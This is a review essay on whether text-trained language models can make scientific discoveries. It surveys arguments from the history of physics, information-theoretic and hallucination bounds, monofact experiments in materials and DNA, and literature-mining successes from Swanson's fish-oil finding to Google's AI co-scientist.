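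Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body?*, questions whether the fix requires a body. People with bodies invented the diagrams and equations of physics, but Farmer argues that a reasoner may not need a body to use them. In Farmer's example, a model looked at a figure from research on gravitational waves. It proposed, and then verified, that the mathematical structure in the figure was equivalent to one that cosmologists use to map matter from the distorted images of distant galaxies. The two fields share almost no distinctive vocabulary, so a keyword search would probably not have connected them. Farmer offers this single example only to counter the claim that such a thing can't happen. The example is also closer to recombination than to what Einstein did, since both structures were already known.

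Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, offer Max Planck as a counterexample. In 1900 Planck proposed that matter and radiation exchange energy only in fixed amounts, given by E = hν, where ν is the frequency of the radiation and h is a constant. He didn't get this by imagining what anything felt like. Balani and Panda also describe a reply to Zahavy by Zheng-Xin, who points out that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations without the lift, by starting from special relativity and quantum field theory and treating gravity as the effect of a massless particle. Feynman already knew the answer, and quantum field theory didn't exist in 1907, but his route shows that imagining the sensation of falling isn't the only way to reach the equations.

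Balani and Panda think the real obstacle is that a model suffers no physical consequences for being wrong, so nothing forces it to abandon a bad rule. They say Planck acted because classical physics predicted that a hot object would give off infinite energy. Historians usually say instead that Planck first found a formula that fitted the latest measurements, and only then looked for assumptions from which he could derive it. If that is right, one of the most famous leaps in physics began with fitting a curve to data, which learning programs do well.

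*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) splits a "jump" into four steps and tests the first two, which are abandoning a default answer that breaks the stated conditions and finding one that satisfies them. Several of the fourteen models it tested on 259 problems managed both steps. Einstein's task was far harder because nobody had stated the conditions for him, but the result is still evidence that a text predictor doesn't always have to give the most familiar answer.

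Zahavy limits his proposal to the physical sciences, so AI's recent proofs in mathematics do not refute it. A fair test would be whether a model can propose a new physical principle that no one has written down.

### Do breakthroughs come from combining ideas?

People often argue that language models can make breakthroughs because most new ideas are combinations of old ones, and a model that has read everything is well placed to combine them. Li, Lin and Wu (2024), in *Can Generative AI Generate Breakthrough Ideas?*, accept that AI is good at combining ideas but argue that breakthroughs happen when a new idea replaces an older one that did the same job. Nobody would combine a candle with a light bulb, for example, because the bulb is a better source of light. A microwave oven with a built-in television combines things that do different jobs. It is new and perhaps useful, but it won't replace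 ovens or televisions.

They tested this on 34.8 million journal articles published between 1900 and 2010. For each article they calculated a disruption index, which is high when later papers cite the article without also citing its references, and measured how far apart the research fields in its reference list were. Articles that drew on more distant fields tended to be less disruptive, in every discipline and period and for teams of every size. When they paired each disruptive article with its most influential reference, 48% of the pairs were in the same field, 24 times the share that random combination would give. They also compared early and later versions of 3,382 papers and found that papers became less disruptive when their authors broadened them.

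This is good evidence that mixing distant fields does not reliably produce breakthroughs, but much weaker evidence that breakthroughs aren't combinations. An idea can replace one thing and still be a combination of others. The light bulb replaced the candle, but the people who made it work combined existing technologies: electric current, carbon filaments and better vacuum pumps. The measure of distance also misses combinations of ideas within one field. And an article with a wide range of sources may give later authors more to cite alongside it, which would lower its disruption score however good the idea was.

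Felin's objection seems to me the more serious one in the debate that Chatterji and colleagues published. There are far too many possible combinations of ideas, and nearly all of them are useless. Ten thousand ideas can form about 50 million pairs and 167 billion groups of three. A list of combinations gives no reason to try a particular one. Felin thinks people choose by using a theory of what might work, whereas a model can only go by which things have appeared together before. Boden had a similar worry about computers, and pretraining has partly answered it. But we have to measure how well a model can judge an untried combination, because we can't infer that from how it was trained.

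### Why predicting can be harder than writing

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, disputed the assumption that a program trained on human text can't become more capable than the humans who wrote it. He pointed out that predicting what someone will write can take much more ability than writing it.

Suppose a web page lists numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. One line reads 54,173,879, then 6,841, then 7,919. The author only had to choose two primes and multiply them. But a model reading from left to right sees the product first, so to predict the rest it has to factorise the number. A computer can easily multiply two primes of several hundred digits, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer factorise their product in a reasonable time. If the page gave the primes first, the model would only have to multiply.

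Yudkowsky's second example is a hash, a code that a computer can easily calculate from a text but that is designed to be infeasible to reverse. If a page shows a hash followed by the original text, predicting the text means reversing the hash. His third example, which matters most for science, is the results section of a paper. Researchers write this section by reporting what happened in their experiment, but a model that has seen only the introduction and methods would have to work out what happened without doing the experiment.

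A paper that leaves out how its authors reached their result is hard to learn from, but it is also harder to predict. To predict it very well, a model would have to compensate for what is missing. The training objective therefore keeps rewarding improvement even after the model is as good as the authors.

But training may not produce an ability just because the objective rewards it. Training changes a model in small steps, and each step has to improve its predictions a little. A model can easily learn that the list contains odd numbers of a certain length, but half-learning to factorise huge numbers may not improve its predictions at all, so there may be no series of small steps that leads to the full ability. Lists of primes are also a tiny part of the training data, and the model can improve its predictions more by using its limited capacity for grammar and common facts.

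In one of the main replies, a commenter similarly argued that knowing what would minimize a loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) tells us very little about what a system will do. People have reasons to predict winning lottery numbers too, but they still can't. The commenter also objected to Yudkowsky's statement that GPT models are trained on a harder task than being a human. The human brain also tries to predict what it will sense next, and doing that perfectly would be just as hard, since people look at things like particle collider data. It therefore makes more sense to ask what a brain or model with limited resources will learn.

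Yudkowsky replied that he had only meant to refute the argument that a model trained on human text can't become smarter than the people who wrote the text. The commenter agreed that this argument was wrong, though neither of them had shown how far above the human level training would take a model. The commenter added that GPT-4 was superhuman in breadth but needed more data than people do to learn a pattern. According to Felin and Holweg, a child hears about 36.5 million words by the age of five, while a large model in early 2024 trained on some 13 trillion pieces of text, roughly 350,000 times as many.

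### Popper on predicting discoveries

Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism* argues that nobody can scientifically predict the future growth of knowledge, because we can't know today what we will only know tomorrow. This seems to imply that a predictor of text can't go beyond the people who wrote it. Alasdair MacIntyre later illustrated Popper's argument with a conversation in the Stone Age. Someone predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years, and a friend asks what a wheel is. By explaining the rim, the spokes and the axle, the first person has already invented it.

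Someone can predict that chemists will find a better battery material by 2035 without knowing which material it will be, but predicting in detail what their paper will say requires already knowing the material. Likewise, if a language model could write out next year's breakthrough paper today, the breakthrough would have happened today, and it would make no sense to say that the model had "only" predicted it.

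So predicting a discovery in full amounts to making it. We therefore can't tell whether a system can make discoveries just from knowing that it is a predictor.

One complication is that language models predict with probabilities. A model might give a 1% chance to each of a hundred possible explanations of a disease, one of which is correct. It would score better than a model that had ruled out the correct explanation, but it wouldn't have discovered the cause, because someone would still have to find out which of the hundred was right.

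### A chess program that beat its teachers

Researchers have shown in one setting that a model trained only to predict people can outperform all of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on the written moves of chess games from the website Lichess, without giving them the rules, the board or the players' ratings. A model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, a weak amateur level, played at roughly 1450 to 1500. A model trained on players rated up to 1300 also reached about 1500.

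The explanation is a form of majority voting. Suppose three advisers are each right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all three are right is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34.3%. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 44.1%. So the majority will be right 78.4% of the time, more often than any one adviser.

A chess model can do the same thing with thousands of players. Imagine a position in which 40% of players find the best move and the rest are spread evenly over ten different mistakes, with 6% choosing each one. A model that imitated the players exactly would play the best move 40% of the time, while one that always picked the most common move would play it every time. A setting called temperature controls how strongly a model favors the likeliest move. At a temperature of 1, the model chooses each move as often as it predicts the players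 would, and close to 0 it almost always chooses the likeliest one. Zhang and colleagues proved that, under their simplifying assumptions, a model that imitates its sources exactly can't beat the best of them, but that lowering the temperature sometimes makes this possible. The chess models surpassed the players they learned from only at low temperatures.

Voting helps only if people make different mistakes. If the three advisers all learned from the same faulty textbook and always make the same mistakes, the majority will still be right only 70% of the time. This may be why a third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in those players' moves. They suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a stronger player who makes random errors, but that random errors don't fully explain the difference between players rated 1500 and 2000.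 Felin and Holweg's example also involves shared mistakes, since a vote among the astronomers of 1633 would have put the Earth at the centre.

Voting also can't produce an idea that none of the voters had. If no player would ever consider a certain move, the average probability of that move is zero, and lowering the temperature won't raise it. Zhang and colleagues say their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not. The program plays like a weak player who has stopped blundering. Most positions after about the fifteenth move have never occurred before, so the program has to generalise, but it does so from the kinds of moves that earlier players made.

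Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, describe two other ways for a model to surpass its sources. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, on paragraphs by simulated experts, who wrote about a made-up world so that the model couldn't have learned the facts elsewhere. Voting worked well here too. With 100 experts who each had only 20% of the facts right, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly, because the experts' wrong answers were all different. A model can also do better than any single expert when experts write mostly about what they know, because it then learns law mainly from lawyers and cryptography mainly from cryptographers.

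The remaining way, combining facts from different sources, does yield statements that none of the sources could have made. Suppose one expert knows which town a person was born in, and another knows who founded that town. Neither can say who founded the person's birthplace, but a model that has learned both facts might be able to. Abreu and colleagues argue that this can happen when joining facts is a simpler solution for the model than memorising every answer separately. Swanson made a discovery of this kind when he linked fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome.

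## How many unseen truths can a text-trained model state?

A model that combines facts from two writers can state a truth that neither of them wrote. Several groups have tried to work out how often this should happen and how many falsehoods the model will also produce. Their theory has to address an old mathematical result that seems to rule out getting any new knowledge from text.

### What computing on text cannot add

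Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, measured information by how much it reduces uncertainty. The result of a fair coin toss carries one bit. If a witness who is right 90% of the time writes down how the coin landed, the note gives about 0.53 bits of information about the result. People can copy the note, translate it or feed it into a supercomputer, but nobody who has only the note can name the result correctly more than 90% of the time.

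This is an example of the data-processing inequality, which Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, write as I(Y;W) ≤ I(X;W). Here W is a feature of the world, X is the data people have collected about it, and Y is whatever someone computes from those data. The letter I stands for mutual information, the number of bits one thing provides about another.

The output of a language model trained on the chemical literature can't contain more information about a compound's melting point than the literature does. If everything in print fits 80°C and 120°C equally well, no amount of reasoning will show which is right, and someone has to measure it.

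A text-trained model is limited by what the literature contains, which includes things no one has noticed. The melting points of fifty similar compounds may together provide a lot of information about the melting point of another. When Swanson connected fish oil with Raynaud's syndrome, he used information that was already published and added no Shannon information about the disease.

The inequality also assumes that the model receives no outside information. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) examines models that train on text written by other models, and finds that the inequality limits such training only if the process is closed. The limit no longer applies once the process includes an outside signal correlated with the subject, such as a verifier or an environment that the model can act on. Random numbers inside the model can help it explore, but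 they don't remove the limit because they carry no information about the subject.

### Truths that are already there but costly to reach

Mathematics produces no information by Shannon's measure, which ignores limits on computation. The definition of π fixes its trillionth decimal digit, so someone who knew the definition and could compute without limit would learn nothing from being told that digit. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number above 2. It too follows from axioms that mathematicians had accepted long before Andrew Wiles proved it in 1994. Mathematicians still learned something from the proof, because they can't see all the consequences of their axioms at once.

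Finzi and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess from the rules by playing against itself. A short description covers both the rules and the learning procedure, so according to the classical theory, AlphaZero gained almost no information. Yet it became better than any human player, and what it learned takes megabytes to store.

They propose a different measure, epiplexity, for learners with limited computing power. It is based on compressing a collection of data into a two-part message, with a program that captures the patterns followed by the detail that the program fails to predict. Among the programs that run within a set time, epiplexity is the length in bits of the one that makes the whole message shortest. The expected length of the other part measures how random the data look to a learner with that much time. Pure noise has almost no epiplexity because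 it has no patterns, and 010101... has almost none because a tiny program captures it.

Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata to show that computing can create this kind of information. These are rows of cells, each on or off, in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. The team ran three such rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. The models mastered rule 15 quickly and had little to learn from it. On rule 30 they made no progress, because its output looks random to a learner with limited computing power. On rule 54 they kept improving with more computing power and learned a lot of structure. The three rules are about equally short, and under each one the first row completely determines the last.

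Another of their experiments supports Yudkowsky's argument that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. A program wrote sequences of eight symbols using a random table of probabilities for which symbol follows which. The model saw only part of the table. The program looked up its probabilities, but the model learned to work out the missing ones from the sequence so far, which the program could not do. The model succeeded because the inference was fairly easy. In a harder version, based on rule 30, the computing power needed to learn the task grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells.

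*Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026), a paper on checking AI results in fundamental physics, draws the same distinction between what data contain in theory and what a limited observer can extract from them. None of this guarantees discoveries. Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures how much structure a model picks up, not whether that structure is useful for a given task.

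The distinction helps explain why AI could go so far in mathematics without a laboratory. A proof checker's verdict follows from the rules of logic, so it adds no information, in Shannon's sense, to the axioms, but it saves the model effort on arguments that don't work. A measured melting point, by contrast, may be information that no text contains.

### Estimating what a sample has missed

So new truths can come out of old text. To estimate how many, we need to know how much is missing from the training text. I. J. Good published a way to estimate this in 1953, developing an idea of Alan Turing's.

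Suppose a birdwatcher notes down ten birds: four sparrows, three robins, a wren, a heron and an owl. We can estimate the chance that the next bird will be a new species by dividing the number of species that appear exactly once by the number of birds, which gives 3/10, or 30%. This makes sense because, if we take each bird off the list in turn, only the wren, the heron and the owl would have been new to someone who had seen just the other nine.

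That 30% is an estimate of the missing mass, the total probability of all the species the sample missed. Ten birds are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the estimate improves quickly as the sample grows. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that an estimate from a million independent observations will be within about half a percentage point of the truth at least 95% of the time. In training data, the counterpart of a species seen once is a monofact, a fact that appears exactly once.

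The estimate measures how often the birdwatcher should expect to meet a new species, not how many new species there are. It also covers only birds that visit this wood, so penguins contribute nothing to the missing mass. In the same way, the missing mass of a body of text covers the true statements that the same writers would make if they kept writing as before, and it doesn't obviously include things that none of them knows.

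### Why a good predictor states falsehoods

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) used this estimate to explain why calibrated language models hallucinate, meaning that they state plausible falsehoods. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain. Roughly, a language model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability appear in real text about that often, on average. Pretraining pushes models toward calibration because it rewards accurate prediction.

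Suppose the training data includes posts about what people had for lunch, and half of those posts describe a lunch that no other post mentions.

1. By the Good–Turing estimate, about half of all future lunch posts will describe lunches that are not in the training data.
2. A calibrated model therefore gives about half of its probability to lunches that it has never seen.
3. It can't tell which of these lunches took place, and vastly more lunches did not take place than did.
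4. So about half of the lunches that it describes will be false.

In general, the hallucination rate is at least the monofact rate minus the model's calibration error and two terms that are usually small. This holds for any model design, even if the training data contain no mistakes.

Kalai and Vempala don't think hallucination is inevitable, despite their title. Developers can train a model further so that it hallucinates less, though this makes it somewhat less calibrated. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, deliberately made models overconfident about facts they had learned well, which reduced hallucination. The theorem also covers only what Kalai and Vempala call arbitrary facts, which no rule determines. A model can learn the rule behind a systematic fact, such as 572 < 120,523, so they see no statistical reason for it to get such facts wrong.

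Their assumptions leave almost no room for discovery. They assume that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. If a million of a trillion unseen statements are true, each has a one-in-a-million chance of being true, so a model can expect to put at most a millionth of its probability on new truths, however it distributes that probability. This is an assumption about the world, not a finding about models. It is reasonable for facts such as what someone ate for lunch, but not for chemistry, where the known compounds make some untested ones much more likely to exist than others.

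### Innovation without feedback

In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) keep this assumption but do not require the model to be calibrated. They define innovation as a model giving any probability to statements outside its training data, and they prove that a model that innovates will almost certainly hallucinate. If the model spreads this probability over many unseen statements, nearly all of them will be false. If it puts most of it on one statement, that statement is probably false too, because nothing in the data favours it.

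If there are at most a million truths in total and a trillion unseen statements, Das and Srivastava's bound implies, with 99% confidence, that at least 99.99% of the probability a model gives to unseen statements falls on false ones. Kalai and Vempala needed an additional assumption to show that more training data wouldn't solve the problem, but Das and Srivastava show it without that assumption. On their account, a model can avoid hallucination completely only by never saying anything new.

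Much of this apparent limit on what models can discover comes from the definitions. In this framework, a fact is a statement that the source of the training data has some chance of producing. Das and Srivastava point out that a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it said something that Wikipedia does not. A correct proof that nobody had written down would be a hallucination by that standard.

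Das and Srivastava also tested the link on 2,350 customer reviews, using simple programs that pick each word based only on the few words before it. People and AI judges then decided whether each new sentence could be a review. The programs that produced more new sentences also produced more that failed this test, at nearly the same rate. But such programs take no account of what a sentence is about, so most of their new sentences were bound to be nonsense. Das and Srivastava say it is unclear whether modern language models behave in the same way. They think innovation leads to hallucination when a model isn't told which of its new statements are wrong. Training with a verifier provides that information.

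### A frontier of plausible candidates

The obvious repair is to let some unseen statements be more plausible than others. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, do this by dividing all possible statements into three groups:

- statements that appear in the training data
- a frontier of unseen candidates that the data make plausible without settling whether they are true
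- everything else, which is almost all false and which Kalai and Vempala's assumption still describes

Each candidate on the frontier has a probability between α and β of being true. A discovery is a true statement on the frontier.

So a model can't state the truths on the frontier without also stating some of the falsehoods. The expected ratio of discoveries to frontier falsehoods lies between α/(1−α) and β/(1−β). If α is 0.1 and β is 0.3, that is between one discovery for every nine falsehoods and three for every seven. If every candidate were as likely to be true as false, the ratio would be one to one. Higher ratios correspond to safe, incremental science, and lower ones to ambitious science, in which most ideas fail.

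The other results concern how much of a model's output consists of discoveries. Write m for the monofact rate, c for the calibration error and ρ for the share of the model's unseen probability that misses the frontier. Leaving out terms that are small for large datasets, the expected share of discoveries is:

- at most β × (m + c)
- at least α × (1 − ρ) × (m − c)

The ceiling holds because a model that predicts well can't put much more probability on the frontier than the missing mass allows, and at most a fraction β of that probability falls on truths. The floor holds because the model must put at least m − c of its probability on unseen statements. A share 1 − ρ of that probability falls on the frontier, and at least a fraction α of this share falls on truths. Both bounds also require that the model never gives a frontier candidate exactly the same probability as a statement it has seen.

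With a monofact rate of 0.2, a calibration error of 0.02, and half of the unseen probability missing the frontier, the ceiling is 0.3 × 0.22 = 0.066 and the floor is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.009. Between 9 and 66 of every thousand statements the model generates should therefore be new truths. Doubling the monofact rate to 0.4 raises the ceiling to 0.126 and the floor to 0.019.

So the monofacts that Kalai and Vempala linked to hallucination are also a sign that there is something left to find. This view of rare facts is helpful but easy to read too much into, because a truth counts as a discovery here if it is missing from the model's training data, even if every chemist knows it. Removing half a library from that data would usually give the model more to "discover" without making it better at science. The theory also doesn't explain how a model recognises a plausible candidate. The formula takes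 that ability, which is most of what people mean by scientific judgment, as the input ρ.

### Testing the theory on materials and DNA

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested whether more monofacts lead to more discoveries. They used two models whose internal numbers are public, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-3-12b-it, with knowledge cutoffs in June and August 2024. They fine-tuned these models, training them a little further on a small set of examples, rather than pretraining their own.

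In the materials task, a model received a set of chemical elements, some target properties and the positions of the atoms in the crystal, but not which element was at each position. It had to give the exact chemical formula. The training examples came from a November 2024 copy of the Materials Project, a public database, and the test used formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 copy.

The researchers counted monofacts by chemical system, the set of elements in a material. All iron oxides, for example, belong to the iron-oxygen system. They varied the share of training examples whose system appeared only once, from 0% to 100%. Each model trained first on 10,000 examples with only the answers, then on 4,000 more with reasoning written by Claude Opus 5.

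In the genetics task, the models received a 200-letter DNA sequence and the changes in its activity that one edit had caused in three types of human cell, and had to name the edit. Here a sequence counted as a monofact if it shared no more than 150 letters with any other training example.

The share of exact answers rose with the monofact rate in both fields and for both models, whether they had one attempt or sixteen. For gpt-oss-20b on the materials task, the share of problems that it solved at least once in sixteen attempts was:

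| Monofact rate | With atom positions | Without atom positions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.3% | 13.9% |
| 0.5 | 22.5% | 15.3% |
| 1 | 27.8% | 20.6% |

The gain is modest, and most of it comes in the upper half of the range. Letting the model reason for longer raised the success rate at every level of monofacts, but the trend remained.

The model also got 21.3% right with no monofacts in its training set. In the theory, the ceiling at that point is only β times the calibration error, plus a small term. The result is compatible with the theory, which covers single statements that a model produces without a prompt, because the experiment gave the model detailed prompts and sixteen attempts. A training set with no monofacts by the researchers' count can also contain thousands of formulas that appear once each. The experiments therefore test the direction of the effect but not the bounds.

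Training gpt-oss-20b on the second set of examples three or five times instead of once removed the effect, and its success rate stayed roughly flat as the monofact rate rose. The repetition made its calibration worse, most of all where there were many monofacts. This is good evidence for the theory, which predicts that calibration error will cancel out the benefit of monofacts.

Training sets with more monofacts are also more varied, which might be a simpler explanation of the main result. To test this, Uzunoglu and colleagues built sets of 10,000 examples that all drew on the same 5,000 chemical systems, and varied the monofact rate from 0 to 0.4. Success still rose with the monofact rate, so the number of systems isn't the whole explanation. But the way examples were spread across systems also changed. At a rate of 0, every system has two examples. At 0.4, 4,000 systems have one example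 each and the other 1,000 have six each. The model may have gained from seeing six materials made of the same elements, rather than from the systems it saw once.

They also tested whether monofacts in one science help with discovery in another. When they mixed genetics examples with the materials examples, success on materials tended to rise, though unevenly, with the monofact rate of the genetics examples. At the highest rate, the model did slightly better than one trained on the materials examples alone. Models trained only on the genetics examples did much worse on materials, whatever the monofact rate. The experiment therefore gives no sign that models learn a general skill for discovery that transfers between fields.

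The theory predicts that discoveries and falsehoods will rise together. Both rose when the researchers tested gpt-oss-20b on unseen materials from the same 2024 copy of the database as the training data. On materials from 2025, discoveries rose but falsehoods fell. Uzunoglu and colleagues explain that the newer materials contain a rather different mix of elements, and that the theory covers only new cases from the same source as the training data. This explanation is reasonable, but it means the theory applies least to the 2025 materials, which are the most interesting cases because they most resemble real discoveries.

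### How far the result reaches

The models in these experiments were solving puzzles with a known form and a single accepted answer. In one training example, the elements are iron, manganese, oxygen, phosphorus and antimony, and the crystal has 36 atoms in its repeating unit. The model has to work out how many atoms of each element that includes, and the answer is MnFe₃Sb₂(PO₄)₆. The DNA task has 600 possible one-letter substitutions, plus insertions.

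Someone also had to find each answer before the researchers could write the question. A chemist looking for a new material can list the properties it should have, but doesn't know where the atoms of an undiscovered crystal are. The second column of results, where the model got only the list of elements, is therefore closer to real use. There, the model found the formula in 13.9% of cases even at the highest monofact rate. Uzunoglu and colleagues note that requiring an exact match also makes the test strict, since a different formula might meet the same requirements. But this is the standard test, and researchers who mined materials papers for word statistics had already used it.

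On the scale of novelty, these results are new facts. They still have value because 72.3% of the test materials contained combinations of elements that were absent from the training examples, so the model can't have copied formulas for those combinations from the examples.

The theory doesn't cover hard mathematics. Uzunoglu and colleagues call a statement "obvious" if the training data already determine whether it is true, and they group these statements with the ones the model has seen. By that standard, Fermat's Last Theorem would have counted as obvious before anyone proved it. Like Shannon's theory, theirs ignores how hard it is to derive what follows from the data. Epiplexity accounts for that difficulty, but nobody has yet combined it with their theory to estimate how many theorems a model could prove.

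Conceptual novelty raises a different problem, which is how to place a new theory on the frontier. The space of statements may be large enough to include the theory, since Kalai and Vempala allow any string of words, and, as Ord said of Darwin and the King James Bible, old words can express a new theory. But to get a number from the bounds, someone has to estimate how probable a candidate is given everything in print. Uzunoglu and colleagues concede that α and β are hard to estimate in practice, even for materials. Nobody can say whether the physics literature of 1907 gave the idea that gravity is the curvature of spacetime a probability of one in ten or one in a billion.

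## Has anything new been found by mining the literature?

The clearest success came in 1986 and involved no language model. Don Swanson, an information scientist with no medical training, proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, in which small arteries in the fingers clamp shut in the cold. He got the idea by combining two sets of medical papers whose authors did not read each other's work.

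### Swanson's missing links

Sometimes one set of papers links A to B and another links B to C, but nobody has linked A to C. *EpiphaNet*, a paper about a later search tool, describes the Raynaud's case, in which A is Raynaud's, B is the state of the blood and C is fish oil. A search for the syndrome found a few reports that patients had unusually thick blood and stiff red cells. Articles on those blood properties that never mentioned Raynaud's showed that eating fish oil made blood thinner and red cells more flexible. Swanson called such published but unconnected findings "undiscovered public knowledge", according to *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*.

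The hypothesis did fairly well when doctors tested it. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports a double-blind trial in which 32 patients took twelve capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil. The researchers exposed them to cold water and timed how long it took for blood to stop flowing in a finger. After six weeks on fish oil, the median time had risen from 31 minutes to 46.5. The researchers could no longer trigger an attack in five of the eleven fish-oil patients with primary Raynaud's, the form with no underlying disease, compared with one of nine on olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another illness did not benefit.

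This trial was small, and its abstract gives a physiological reason for trying fish oil and doesn't mention Swanson. So the trial supports his hypothesis but doesn't show that his paper led anyone to test it. Fish oil has not become a standard treatment for Raynaud's.

In 1988 Swanson published eleven indirect connections between magnesium and migraine. For example, drugs that block calcium from entering cells prevent some migraines, and magnesium has a similar effect. Two trials of magnesium in 1996 had conflicting results. *Prophylaxis of migraine with oral magnesium* (Peikert et al.) reported that attacks fell by 42% in patients taking magnesium and by 16% in those taking a placebo. *Magnesium in the prophylaxis of migraine* (Pfaffenrath et al.) found no difference. Some doctors now recommend magnesium to prevent migraine, based on positive but mixed evidence.

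These are real discoveries by recombination. They show that the written record can contain a useful medical idea that nobody has noticed, but not that a program can find one. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes a program that used the number of shared links to rank everything indirectly connected to Raynaud's. Fish oil came 1,025th, and when the program started from migraine, magnesium came 166th. A more refined statistical measure put them lower still, at 1,512th and 458th. The paper also points out that Swanson hadn't found either idea through an open-ended search of this kind.

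Later programs did better. One of them, described in *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery*, used only records from before 1988 and ranked magnesium first for migraine. It had learned from examples which linking concepts tend to be useful, and it ignored concepts of the wrong type. That cut the number of links from 2,898 to 61, of which 53 were useful. But Swanson's two cases have become a standard test, so people who build these programs know which answer should rank first and can adjust a program until it does, which a researcher in 1987 could not have done.

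### Ranking materials by the words around them

The next well-known attempt needed no hand-labelled links. In *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019) trained a small program on 3.3 million abstracts. The program gave each word, including each chemical formula, a list of 200 numbers, and adjusted the numbers to get better at predicting which words appear near each other. As a result, words that appear in similar contexts ended up with similar numbers. This method is related to language model pretraining but much simpler. Anubhav Jain, one of the researchers, told Berkeley Lab that the program learned concepts like the periodic table without being told anything about materials science.

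The team then ranked materials by how close their numbers were to those of the word "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn a difference in temperature into electricity. A material could rank high even if no abstract had used that word about it, because it appeared alongside other words that occurred near "thermoelectric". This follows Swanson's A–B–C pattern, but with thousands of weak links instead of one strong one.

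To test the rankings, the researchers cut off the text at a series of past years, starting with 2001, and checked which materials were studied later. Materials in the top 50 were on average eight times as likely as a randomly chosen unstudied material to appear in thermoelectric research within five years. One of the best thermoelectrics now known, a compound of copper, gallium and tellurium, would have ranked in the top five about four years before anyone reported it in 2012.

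This test measures whether people later studied a material, which doesn't always mean the material is good. A paper appears only if the material is promising and somebody thinks of trying it. Sourati and Evans (2023) used the second condition in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*. They built a network that linked each paper to its authors and to the materials and properties it discussed. Their program followed random paths through this network, for instance from a property to a paper, to one of its authors, and then to a material in another of that author's papers. It learned from these paths much as the earlier program had learned from sentences. If many short paths connect a material with a property, some scientist probably knows about both.

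Adding this information improved predictions of future discoveries by up to 400%, in fields that included energy materials and new uses for old drugs. This is impressive forecasting, but it makes the earlier successes harder to interpret, because a program can predict discoveries partly by predicting where scientists will look, which requires no insight into nature.

It also limits how useful the forecasts are, since scientists were going to make those discoveries anyway. *Complementary artificial intelligence designed to augment human discovery* (2022) reverses the method to favour promising materials that lie far from any group of experts in the network. Researchers can't judge such a program by waiting to see what people publish, because it is designed to suggest materials that people won't try soon. Someone has to estimate the material's properties in another way, and eventually make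 it.

These methods are now mostly of historical interest. They could pair a known material with a known property but couldn't explain why the pair might work or how to test it. Language models can do both, and since 2025 most attention has gone to systems built from them.

### Google's AI co-scientist

*Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis and Natarajan, 2025) introduced the best-known of these systems. A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language, and several copies of Google's Gemini model do different jobs. One searches the literature and proposes hypotheses, another criticises them, another groups similar ones, and another combines and improves the best. The system also ranks the hypotheses in a tournament, comparing them in pairs and giving each a rating like a chess player's.

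The ratings come from the system itself, so a high one is not independent evidence that a hypothesis is true. Gottweis and Natarajan checked them against a set of difficult science questions and found that answers with higher ratings were more often right. But those questions already had known answers, and it is much harder to find out whether the ratings are as reliable for untested ideas.

The most famous test concerned phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. A typical phage has a head, which holds its DNA, and a tail, which attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. Each kind of tail fits only certain bacteria. Some stretches of bacterial DNA, known as cf-PICIs (capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands), make their own heads but no tails, yet they turn up in several species of bacteria. José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London spent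 years working out how they get there, and found that the heads can join with tails from many different phages.

Before publishing this, they put the question to the co-scientist. Two days later it returned five possible explanations, ranked, and the first was the one they had confirmed. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), Penadés was so surprised that he emailed Google to ask whether it had got into his computer, which it had not. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues, 2025) adds that some of the system's other suggestions opened new lines of research in the laboratory.

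Much of the answer, but not all of it, was already in print. *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails* (2023), from the Imperial group, reported that these elements make their own heads and take their tails from phages. The remaining step was to suggest that the tails could come from phages other than the usual helper, including ones that infect other species. *Chimeric infective particles expand species boundaries in phage-inducible chromosomal island mobilization* (He et al., 2025) describes the group's own hypothesis as growing out of its earlier work in much the same way. Penadés told New Scientist in 2025 that everything had already been published in separate pieces, and that the system had put them together.

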